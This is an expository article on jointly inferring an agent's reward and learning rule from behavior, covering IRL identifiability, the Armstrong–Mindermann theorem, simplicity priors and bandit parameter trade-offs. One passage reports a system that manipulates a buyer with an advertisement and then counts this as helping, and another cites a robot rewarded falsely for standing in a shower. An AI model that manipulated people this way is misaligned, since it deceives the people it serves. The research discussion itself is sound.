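# Jointly inferring an agent's goals and its learning rule from behavior

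## The inference problem: what is seen and what is hidden

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the inferred goals take the form of a reward function, which represents them as numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to 1964, before it had this name, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behavior reveals the costs behind it. Economists took up versions of the question in the 1970s. Most of this work concerns agents that already act about as well as they can. An agent that is still learning poses a harder problem, because the observer must use the same record of behavior to infer both the agent's goals and the rule by which it turns experience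 into new behavior.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the most enjoyable. Suppose this viewer is new to a film service and picks comedies on eight of the first ten evenings. If the service assumes that the viewer already knows their own taste, it will recommend more comedies. But the viewer may have begun with comedies because a friend praised one, and carried on because the first few were tolerable. The early choices depend on what the viewer likes, but also on what the viewer expected at the outset and how much each evening's experience changed the next choice.

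*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many recommendations a system needs to find the best type of item for such a user. In its model, the system offers one type of item at a time, the user accepts or rejects it, and only the user finds out how good an accepted item was. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each type and rejects an item only when its whole range lies below the range of some other type. Early on, the ranges are wide and the user accepts almost anything, so the system learns little from an acceptance and more from a rejection. For a user with a standard willingness to explore, the number of recommendations needed to find the best type with error probability δ grows like 1/δ. If the system saw the rewards itself, the number would grow only like log(1/δ). Reducing the error probability from 1 in 100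 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies 1/δ by 100 but log(1/δ) by only 2. The system in this model also already knows the form of the user's rule for updating and rejecting, which the film service may not.

### States, rewards and choices

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses MDP/R to denote such a process without its reward function. The observer is often in this position, knowing how the world works but not what the agent wants from it. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence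 of states and actions, along with any outcomes the observer can see. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t.

A two-state example shows how the parts of the problem relate. Each evening the viewer starts on the comedy page (C) or the thriller page (T). The viewer can stay, watching a film from that page and starting there again the next evening, or switch, spending the evening browsing and starting the next one on the other page. The reward is 1 for staying on T and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1/2.

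The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking it and then following a given policy. Here the best policy is to switch away from C and stay on T. Under that policy, staying on T has a Q-value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Switching from C is worth half as much, 1, because the same rewards begin an evening later. Staying on C for one more evening is worth 0.5, and so is leaving T, since the viewer then has to switch back. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. A viewer who starts on C and never leaves it has a regret of 1, because they collect 0 instead of 1.

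Real agents do not always take the best action. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more often. With β = 1, the viewer switches away from C 62% of the time and stays on T 82% of the time. For a given β, these percentages depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state, which causes much of the ambiguity in IRL.

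### The settled expert of ordinary IRL

To infer reward from behavior, an observer needs some account of how the two are connected. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this account the behavioral model and find three in common use, in which the agent is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (maximum causal entropy). The model is misspecified when it is wrong about how the agent plans or learns. Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable with people, since a complete model of how human preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of psychology.

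All three models describe an agent with one fixed policy. The observer can therefore score a candidate reward function by multiplying the probabilities it implies for each recorded choice, and prefer candidates with high scores. The order of the choices does not affect this product. Ten evenings of comedies followed by ten of thrillers get the same score as the same choices shuffled, although a human onlooker would see the original sequence as a person changing their mind.

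The method has still had practical success. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. This improvement is a good reason to use the method, but it is weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are the travelers' own preferences, because a reward function can produce good recommendations without matching anyone's motives.

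*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) calls the assumption of an unchanging policy "stationarity" and lists ordinary ways it fails. People do not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. Someone labeling images may misread the instructions at first. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot gets quicker with practice. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) calls "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) something of a misnomer, because reinforcement learning is about agents that learn from reward, while the agent in IRL has usually finished learning.

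Boltzmann noise does not capture a learner's mistakes, because it describes a settled viewer whose errors are independent from one evening to the next, while a learner's errors depend on its history. These errors can also perpetuate themselves. One dull thriller in the first week can keep a viewer away from the genre for months, preventing the experience that would correct the impression.

### Planners and learning rules

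A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann use it to represent how an agent turns its goals into actions, including its biases and mistakes. The optimal planner returns the best policy, the Boltzmann planner returns the noisy one above, and a short-sighted planner might look only one step ahead. A pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy is called a decomposition of that policy.

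Giles and Chan describe a learner by its parameters w, for instance a table of estimated Q-values, and two functions. The function F turns the parameters into a policy, F(w) = π. The agent follows this policy for one trajectory τ, after which the function L returns new parameters, L(w, τ) = w′, and the cycle repeats with w′. L is the learning rule in the strict sense, but an observer who wants to predict behavior also needs F and the starting parameters.

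In the film example, suppose the viewer starts with all four estimates at zero and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using the estimates in place of the true Q-values. Let L be Q-learning, a standard rule that moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction α of the way toward the reward received plus the estimated discounted value of the best next action. Each evening is one trajectory, and α = 1/2. On a first evening on T, the viewer is equally likely to stay or switch. If the viewer stays, the reward of 1 raises the estimate for staying from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of staying the next evening is 62%, compared with the settled figure of 82%. An observer who mistook 62% for a settled habit would infer a gap of 0.5 between the Q-values of staying and switching, when the true gap is 1.5.

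A planner takes the whole reward function R as input, whereas a learning rule depends on R only through the outcomes the agent has received. If a viewer has never opened the thriller page, raising the reward for thrillers from 1 to 100 may well change the policy a planner returns, but it leaves a learner's behavior so far unchanged. The observer therefore cannot count the absence of thrillers from a learner's record as evidence of dislike.

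Some learners know their goals but not how their actions affect the world. For example, a person demonstrating a task to a robot knows what the task is but has to discover how the controls respond. The same two functions describe this case if the parameters include the learner's beliefs about transitions.

### Three positions for the observer

Research on learning agents differs in what it lets the observer see, and a result proved for one arrangement may fail in another.

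In the most restrictive arrangement, the observer sees the agent's actions but none of the rewards that follow. Chan and colleagues study this as the inverse bandit problem. A bandit is a decision problem with a single state and several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. The recommender of Yao and colleagues also observes only actions. How much information the observer loses depends on how the agent learns. Chan and colleagues give the example of win-stay-lose-shift, where rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner repeats an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0. An observer who knows this rule can infer each reward from the learner's next choice.

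In other cases, the observer sees outcomes but does not know how much the agent values them. Giles and Chan imagine an agent that reaches for an apple but, by bad luck, gets a banana. The observer sees the banana but does not know which fruit the agent prefers. Their algorithm simulates one learner for each candidate reward function. It fills in the rewards the agent would have received under that candidate, applies L to them, and checks how well the resulting policy predicts the next trajectory. Candidates that predict well gain probability. The algorithm must be given F, L and the starting parameters, so it can infer the agent's goals only when the learning rule is already known.

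These arrangements differ less than they seem to when rewards are deterministic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give their observer states and actions but no rewards. In their model, though, the state and action determine the reward, so an observer who knew the learning rule could work out the rewards under each hypothesis, as Giles and Chan do. But if a viewer's enjoyment of a film varies randomly from one evening to the next and isn't recorded, the observer has to average over all the sequences of rewards the viewer might have had.

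Finally, the observer may know the rewards and want only the learning rule. A psychologist who pays volunteers for correct answers is roughly in this position, provided that the volunteers care about the money and not much about boredom or effort. Rawat and Rust describe a similar case from professional tennis. Economists assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, which let them infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in different directions. They recovered beliefs rather than a learning rule, but they also held one unknown fixed and solved for the other. Ordinary IRL does the reverse, fixing the planner and solving for the reward, while in the joint problem the observer can fix neither the reward nor the planner.

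### Ambiguity about reward, and ambiguity about rationality

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the assumptions made. Reward functions are usually not identifiable, even when the agent is an expert that has finished learning and the observer knows exactly how it plans. The table lists four reward functions for the film viewer, with the Q-values under the best policy in brackets.

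| Reward function | C, stay | C, switch | T, stay | T, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 (0.5) | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 0 (0.5) |
| Original plus 1 | 1 (2.5) | 1 (3) | 2 (4) | 1 (2.5) |
| Original times 10 | 0 (5) | 0 (10) | 10 (20) | 0 (5) |
| Shaped | 0 (0.5) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | −2 (−1.5) |

The best policy is the same in every row. Adding 1 to every reward raises all the Q-values by 2 and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Multiplying every reward by 10 widens the gaps but keeps the actions in the same order. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both operations as a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states are equivalent. But multiplying the rewards by 10 makes a Boltzmann-rational agent choose the best action more consistently,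 so the change is undetectable from behavior only if β also falls to a tenth of its old value.

Reward shaping produced the last row. It adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Here Φ is 0 on C and 2 on T. Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it cannot change how two actions there compare. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the corresponding result for agents that maximize reward plus entropy. Yet the shaped rewards describe a strange viewer who enjoys arriving at the thriller page, gets nothing from the thrillers themselves, and hates to leave. Cao and colleagues explain why such alternatives exist by counting free numbers. With two states and two actions, the reward function has four and the policy only two, which leaves one number per state undetermined.

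Which row is true hardly matters as long as the environment stays the same, and Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. It can matter when the environment changes. Suppose the service withdraws its thrillers, so that pressing "switch" on the comedy page leaves the viewer where they were. Under the original rewards, no action has any value any more, and a viewer with β = 1 presses the button half the time. If the shaped numbers are the true reward for each state and action, pressing it still gives a reward of 1, and the viewer does so on 73% of evenings. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that explain the same behavior under one set of transitions can predict different behavior under another.

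That is also why observing the agent in a second environment can help. Cao and colleagues prove, for agents that maximize reward plus entropy, that two sufficiently different environments leave only the additive constant undetermined. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state in advance. This is a structural assumption, a restriction the observer places on the agent, the reward or the set of tasks so that inference can succeed. If the viewer is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows β, setting the reward for switching to 0 on both pages singles out the original row, but if β is unknown, the row multiplied by 10 fits equally well. Kang calls the assumption a normalization and not a restriction, whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are partly right, because the assumption never stops the model from fitting the observed policy,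 but it yields the wrong forecast for the day the thrillers disappear if the shaped row is the true one.

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the viewer turns rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, a different kind of ambiguity appears. Suppose one viewer follows win-stay-lose-shift, returning to a genre after a good evening and leaving it after a bad one, and finds thrillers good on 70% of evenings and comedies on 30%. A second viewer does the reverse, returning after a bad evening and leaving after a good one, and finds thrillers good on 30% of evenings and comedies on 70%. Both repeat thrillers 70% of the time and comedies 30% of the time, so any record of choices is equally likely under either explanation. But the first viewer is better off with thrillers and the second with comedies. Unlike an ambiguity about the units of reward, this one affects what a service should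 recommend. If it picks the wrong explanation, it recommends the worse genre, which makes a good evening 40 percentage points less likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from the familiar ones because observing the agent in more environments may not remove it. They prove that behavior cannot resolve it without further assumptions. Seeing outcomes doesn't help the film service either if it doesn't know how much the viewer values them. If it records that a film ended sadly and that the viewer then chose more films like it, the viewer may like sad endings and repeat choices that pleased them, or dislike sad endings and repeat choices that didn't.

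## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from the way they are pursued

More data would not resolve the film viewer's ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has complete knowledge of the environment and the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. This observer can already predict every action, so watching longer would teach it nothing. Its only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

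### A planner for every reward function

The argument assumes that the agent's policy π assigns one action to each state. It allows the reward function R to be any function that gives each state-action pair a number between −1 and 1, and the planner to be any function from reward functions to policies.

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

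This planner is a strange account of a person. It describes a viewer who would watch thrillers whatever they enjoyed. But the premises allow it, and an observer who wants to exclude it needs a reason that does not come from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in terms of probability. To judge how well R explains π, a Bayesian observer computes

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

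The term P(p) is the observer's prior belief about how the agent plans. The sum cannot be computed without this prior, and the prior cannot be derived from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of David Hume's is–ought problem, the difficulty of deriving what ought to be from what is, where behavior corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought".

The second half of the theorem is that any planner p that can produce π does so for some reward function. If the agent chooses a thriller one evening, that rules out a planner that always returns comedies, but behavior rules out few planners and no reward functions.

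### The cost of acting on a guess

The ambiguity matters because reward functions compatible with the same behavior can favor different actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can lead to bad outcomes, using a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot gets a high but false reward for standing in the shower. If the errors can take any form, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. An observer who allows any planner is in the same position, with behavior taking the place of the faulty signal.

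The proof is short. Suppose the observer builds an assistant that follows a policy σ on the agent's behalf, and let V(σ) be the total reward the agent can expect under R. If every reward changes sign, so does the total, which becomes −V(σ). The assistant's regret is then

- max V − V(σ) if the true reward function is R, and
- V(σ) − min V if the true reward function is −R.

The two regrets add up to max V − min V for every policy σ, so at least one of them is at least half of that. When R is chosen to make max V − min V as large as possible, this difference is the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret.

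Suppose a film service must pick one film for a viewer who values one of two genres at +1 and the other at −1. If the service picks a thriller, its regret is 0 or 2, depending on which genre the viewer prefers. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 either way, half the maximum. In the worst case, then, a service that studies the viewer's whole policy and acts on its best guess does worse than one that ignores the viewer and tosses a coin.

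The bound covers only the worst case, not how often it occurs. A service with a well-founded prior over planners could be expected to do much better than a coin flip. But the bound shows that a good guarantee must come from that prior, since behavior alone provides none.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which the observer has an incentive to choose the wrong decomposition. Suppose a system uses a manipulative advertisement to get someone to buy a product. One pair of planner and goals that fits the purchase describes a rational person who wants the product. Another describes a person whose planner was overridden by the advertisement, while their goals stayed the same. If the system adopts the first pair, it will count its manipulation as helping the buyer.

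### From planners to learning rules

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an agent with a fixed policy. They remark in a footnote that their setting also covers behavior that depends on the past, because the state can include the agent's whole history. This subsection derives the extension to learners from that remark, but they do not state it as a theorem.

If the state is the complete record of a viewer's evenings so far, a viewer who chooses comedies in the first week and thrillers in the tenth follows a single fixed policy, which assigns a choice to each possible record. The theorem applies to this policy, so for any reward function, some planner produces the policy from it.

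This does not fully cover learning rules because, unlike planners, they depend on rewards only through past outcomes. The argument must therefore use only rules that depend on rewards in this way. In Giles and Chan's notation, L updates the agent's parameters w after each trajectory, and F turns the parameters into a policy.

A learning rule may ignore reward. Suppose w is the record of everything that has happened, L adds the latest trajectory to that record, and F looks up what the observed agent does after such a record. This learner reproduces the agent's behavior under every reward function because it never uses the reward.

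An agent with a reversed goal behaves like the original agent if its learning rule also reverses the sign of reward. Suppose the rule L and the reward function R describe the agent correctly. Define a new rule that multiplies each incoming reward by −1 and then applies L. An agent with this rule and the reward function −R makes the same updates as the original. If L is Q-learning, the two agents' estimated Q-values match after every trial, so even an observer who could read the estimates could not choose between the two explanations. The same ambiguity occurs in the models that researchers fit to choice data, where a negative β can cancel a reversed reward.

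Other reward functions can explain the same behavior too. If outcomes with different rewards under R also have different rewards under R′, a learning rule can convert each R′ reward into the corresponding R reward and then apply L. For example, a viewer who values comedies at 0.3 and thrillers at 0.1 could learn exactly like one who values them at 0 and 1. The first viewer does respond to their own rewards, but in an unusual way.

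The regret bound also applies when the agent is learning, because its proof requires only that R and −R both remain possible. Watching an agent learn therefore does not solve the problem if the observer will accept any learning rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain guarantees by assuming either that the learner's average regret vanishes or that the learner converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy. They prove that some guarantees are impossible even under these assumptions.

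### Two levers and two tokens

An agent has two levers. The left gives a red token and the right gives a blue one. The agent pulls left, then right, then left twice more. The observer sees the levers and tokens but not what the tokens are worth to the agent. The table gives three explanations for the agent's choices. In the seeking and avoiding explanations, the agent tries each lever once and then pulls the one with the higher estimate. Estimates start at 0 and move halfway toward a target after each pull.

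| Explanation | Red token | Blue token | Learning rule | Estimates after four pulls (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking red | +1 | −1 | Target is the reward | 0.875, −0.5 |
| Avoiding red | −1 | +1 | Target is the reward times −1 | 0.875, −0.5 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Try each lever once, then stay with the first | None |

The observer might try to settle the question by swapping the tokens after the fourth pull, so that the left lever gives blue. The red-seeking agent's estimate for the left lever then falls to −0.06 after the fifth pull and −0.53 after the sixth. The second value is below its estimate of −0.5 for the right lever, so it switches on the seventh pull. The agent avoiding red does the same, while the indifferent agent keeps pulling left.

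If the real agent switches on the seventh pull, the observer can discard this indifferent rule, but another one fits perfectly. Suppose the agent keeps a score for each lever and pulls the lever with the higher score. After each pull, it moves that lever's score halfway toward +1 if the token is red and halfway toward −1 if it is blue, although the tokens are worth nothing to it. This agent does the same arithmetic as the one seeking red, and only the interpretation of the numbers differs. The interpretation matters to anyone trying to help, because a gift of red tokens benefits an agent that seeks them, harms one that dislikes them and makes no difference to an indifferent one.

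### Preferring the simplest explanation

Most people would immediately say that the agent wants red tokens, and many would justify this as the simplest explanation. Appeals to simplicity solve similar problems elsewhere. For instance, without assumptions, a finite set of data gives no reason to prefer one prediction about the next observation over another, but an observer who considers simple patterns more likely can still learn.

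Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy π.

One pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the indifferent planner p_π, which returns π for any reward. Another combines the greedy planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. This pair describes an agent that only wants to do what it does. The last pair negates both the planner and the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Combined with −R_π, it describes an agent that always takes the action it dislikes most.

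To show that these pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann build them from six basic operations.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A planner p | The pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | A reward function R | The pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f₄ | A pair (p, R) | The pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | A policy π | The indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | A policy π | The reward function R_π |

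Each operation should take only a few lines of code. The greedy planner, for example, needs a loop over the actions and a comparison. Given any pair that fits the agent, f₃ recovers the policy, f₅ turns the policy into an indifferent planner, and f₁ adds the zero reward. The sequence f₃, f₆, f₂ produces the greedy pair, and adding f₄ at the end reverses that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if each of these three sequences, and f₄ alone, adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program for any pair.

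Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the policy. This follows from applying the sequences to the simplest pair. If the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 200, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,200. Proposition 8 states that a pair (p, R) and its reversal (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c bits, because f₄ turns each into the other.

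Both propositions are proved, but they do not show that a preference for simplicity selects a degenerate pair. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit, so even a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. Suppose the sensible pair, the one people would endorse, were the simplest of all. The degenerate pairs could then be slightly longer because their shortest programs contained the sensible pair as a component. That would be consistent with Proposition 7, and the prior could still favor the sensible pair.

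Proposition 8 similarly shows that any advantage of a goal over its reverse is at most c bits, though the two need not be equally probable. Those few bits may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, so they are a poor basis for inferring whether someone likes thrillers.

### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is complete only if the sensible pair's complexity is well above the minimum, which they state as Conjecture 9. They support it with three qualitative arguments rather than a proof, and explain that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the whole problem.

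One argument for the conjecture is that human biases are detailed. In an experiment by the behavioral economist Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must specify how strong this anchoring effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. It therefore implies a particular regret in every state, whereas a degenerate pair implies a trivial pattern of regret. But the conjecture holds only if the sensible pair contains a lot of information that the policy does not, and much of this detail is already in the policy, which specifies what each person would pay after seeing each number.

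The argument from disagreement starts from evidence that people interpret the same behavior differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If one policy supports many human interpretations, a description of the sensible pair must also specify which interpretation is meant. How much longer this makes the description depends on the number of independent choices. Selecting one of a thousand interpretations takes about ten bits, but deciding separately whether each of ten thousand habits is a mistake or a preference could take ten thousand bits. Armstrong and Mindermann don't estimate the number of choices, but the variety of human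 behavior makes a large number plausible.

Finally, they point out, as evidence rather than proof, that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive people's goals from their behavior. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a short program can exist without anyone finding it, and no general method exists for finding the shortest one.

The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproved for people, and much less plausible for simple agents. In the lever example, the explanation that the agent seeks red tokens is about as short as any other, so a preference for simplicity doesn't count against it. But that preference barely favors it over the explanation that reverses both the goal and the learning rule, which adds only two minus signs.

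### Programming languages, computing time and more environments

Complexity depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0" and all other pairs have very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in such a language, and that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. But such a language would not help the observer much, because designing it requires already knowing the sensible pair. A less extreme language, with built-in concepts from human psychology, might well lead to better inferences, but that would be because its designers had put assumptions about people into it.

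A different objection is that the degenerate pairs are short but slow. To find the best action under R_π, the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this in their Appendix A with two measures that add either the running time or its logarithm to program length. Neither measure penalizes the indifferent pair, because its planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. For the other two pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann allow the planner to read the program that computes the reward, so it can recognize a program of the form "run the policy and compare" and run the policy just once. They only sketch the proof, but the trick hardly matters on the logarithmic measure, because with 50 actions a fiftyfold slowdown adds less than six bits.

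The appendix also covers limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. This fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But one could get around this requirement by dividing the states into two groups, using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other, and adjusting the division until the two complexities balanced.

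Observing an optimal agent in more environments helps, because a rich enough class of environments removes all ambiguity about its reward except what Amin and Singh treat as a choice of units. When the planner is unknown, new environments can still eliminate specific hypotheses, just as swapping the tokens eliminated one indifferent rule, but they cannot separate a planner p and reward R from −p and −R. If the first pair produces the observed behavior in some environment, so does the second, and this holds in every environment the observer could add.

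### Earlier and later attempts

Paul Christiano had described much the same difficulty in an earlier essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it wide open how this observer could find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The essay contains no theorem, but it explains why the split into planner and reward matters. An observer who only wants to predict or imitate a person can do so from the policy, and a more accurate model is always better. An observer who wants to do better than the person has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". A simple error model may be adequate for driving, but probably not for designing a city.

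Asking the agent about its goals does not by itself remove the ambiguity, because its answers are also actions and Christiano's table already includes them. To treat "I like red tokens" as evidence that the agent likes red tokens, the observer must assume that the agent tends to report its goals correctly. Statements are still useful in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accepts that inferring rewards is impossible in full generality, and adds that behavior is often an inefficient way to communicate preferences. For example, it is easier to say that one would like coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days in a row.

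*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes to infer a person's utility function, a measure of how good outcomes are for that person, from an AI system's model of what the person would do. It uses a simplicity prior on the grounds that people probably have fairly simple utility functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows that this prior is not enough. The indifferent planner produces the same behavior whatever the utility function is, so the simplest utility function, which assigns zero to everything, can fit any behavior unless the proposal also restricts the planners it considers.

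*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann but argues that behavior can reveal an agent's utility function. Kosoy's approach scores each combination of a utility function and a set of initial beliefs about the world. The score is the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the observed agent, judged by that utility function and those beliefs, minus the length of the program that describes them. If the description takes 1,000 bits and the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 5,000, the score is 4,000. A contrived utility function that rewards the agent for following its own policy takes about 5,000 bits to describe, so its score is about 0.

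The score excludes the greedy pair and the other degenerate pairs too. A trivial program does as well as the agent if the utility function is zero everywhere, and almost any program does better if the function is the reverse of what the agent achieves. But the score favors goals that the agent is good at achieving, so Kosoy assumes that the agent is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only when the observer makes no such assumption.

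It is not yet known whether competence is enough to identify an agent's goal. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but later conceded that this is false as stated, though other versions might be true. If the utility is changed to zero after an action that the agent never takes, the policy stays optimal. Kosoy also expects the inference to become exact only for agents of unlimited competence, whose behavior cannot be improved. For agents as fallible as people, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out the practical obstacle that computing Kosoy's measure requires searching over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, the idealized computers that define program length.

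*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* instead proposes first measuring an agent's competence by how well it obtains things that are useful for almost any goal, such as energy. Differences between equally competent agents can then indicate their goals. An agent that fills the universe with paperclips and one that fills it with staples might gather energy equally well and differ only in what they make. This assumes that an agent skilled at gathering resources also uses them for what it wants. The essay acknowledges that the results also depend on how the observer thinks the agent is built. An observer who believed in Newtonian physics might watch an agent build a quantum computer and conclude that it had an odd preference for certain arrangements of matter.

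### Normative assumptions

The theorem also applies to people, even though they infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behavior. Agreement is evidence that people share such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. For example, two observers who take every smile as a sign of pleasure will agree that a nervous, smiling stranger is pleased, and both may be wrong.

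Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, since people make systematic mistakes, and assuming only simplicity is too weak. Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions between these two will let an observer infer the rest from data. They mention, as a promising start, the work that became Shah and colleagues' method of learning the planner.

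Everitt and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about how small that set can be. They consider agents that know certain states have accurate reward signals and that at most a few others do not. They construct cases in which an agent that reasons correctly from this knowledge still loses almost as much reward as possible. With ten states whose signals are in doubt, it can lose 90% of the maximum reward per step in the long run. Their result concerns faulty reward signals rather than behavior, but it shows that a plausible assumption can leave the worst case almost unchanged.

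Armstrong and Mindermann's Appendix C uses a poker game to illustrate one possible normative assumption. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with one specific pair of cards, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and she calls. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but Alice's call fits both, because she could have judged from the cards that she will probably win or from Bob's confidence that he probably will.

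Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. They write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read the programs would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. This uses more than behavior, but we still have to assume that a variable named "P_win" represents the probability of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

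## Reward size, learning rate, choice noise and belief: what can be traded for what

Many of the rival explanations in the last section relied on contrived planners and learning rules. An observer can exclude most of them by assuming that it knows the form of the agent's learning rule and needs to estimate only a few numbers, such as how fast the agent learns, how consistently it chooses and how much it values each outcome. Psychologists and experimental economists usually work this way, fitting these numbers to records of choices. Even then, a change in some of the numbers can be offset by a change in others, leaving behavior the same, and some effects can be told apart only with a lot of data.

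### A bandit with two arms

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The observer sees each choice and whether a reward followed (r = 1) or not (r = 0). A reward is worth v to the agent, and no reward is worth nothing. The agent keeps an estimate Q for each arm, starting at zero, and after each choice it updates the estimate for the arm it chose:

Q := Q + α(v·r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for researchers who fit such models, uses the same rule with v = 1. The agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula, so the logarithm of the odds of choosing arm 1 over arm 2 is β(Q₁ − Q₂). The estimates therefore affect behavior only after multiplication by β. Multiplying the whole update by β gives

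βQ := βQ + α(βv·r − βQ).

The quantity βQ starts at zero, and its later values depend only on the outcomes, α and the product βv. An agent with β = 1 and v = 2 therefore behaves exactly like one with the same α but β = 4 and v = 0.5. However many trials we observe, we cannot distinguish an agent that cares a lot about the reward but chooses erratically from one that cares little but chooses consistently.

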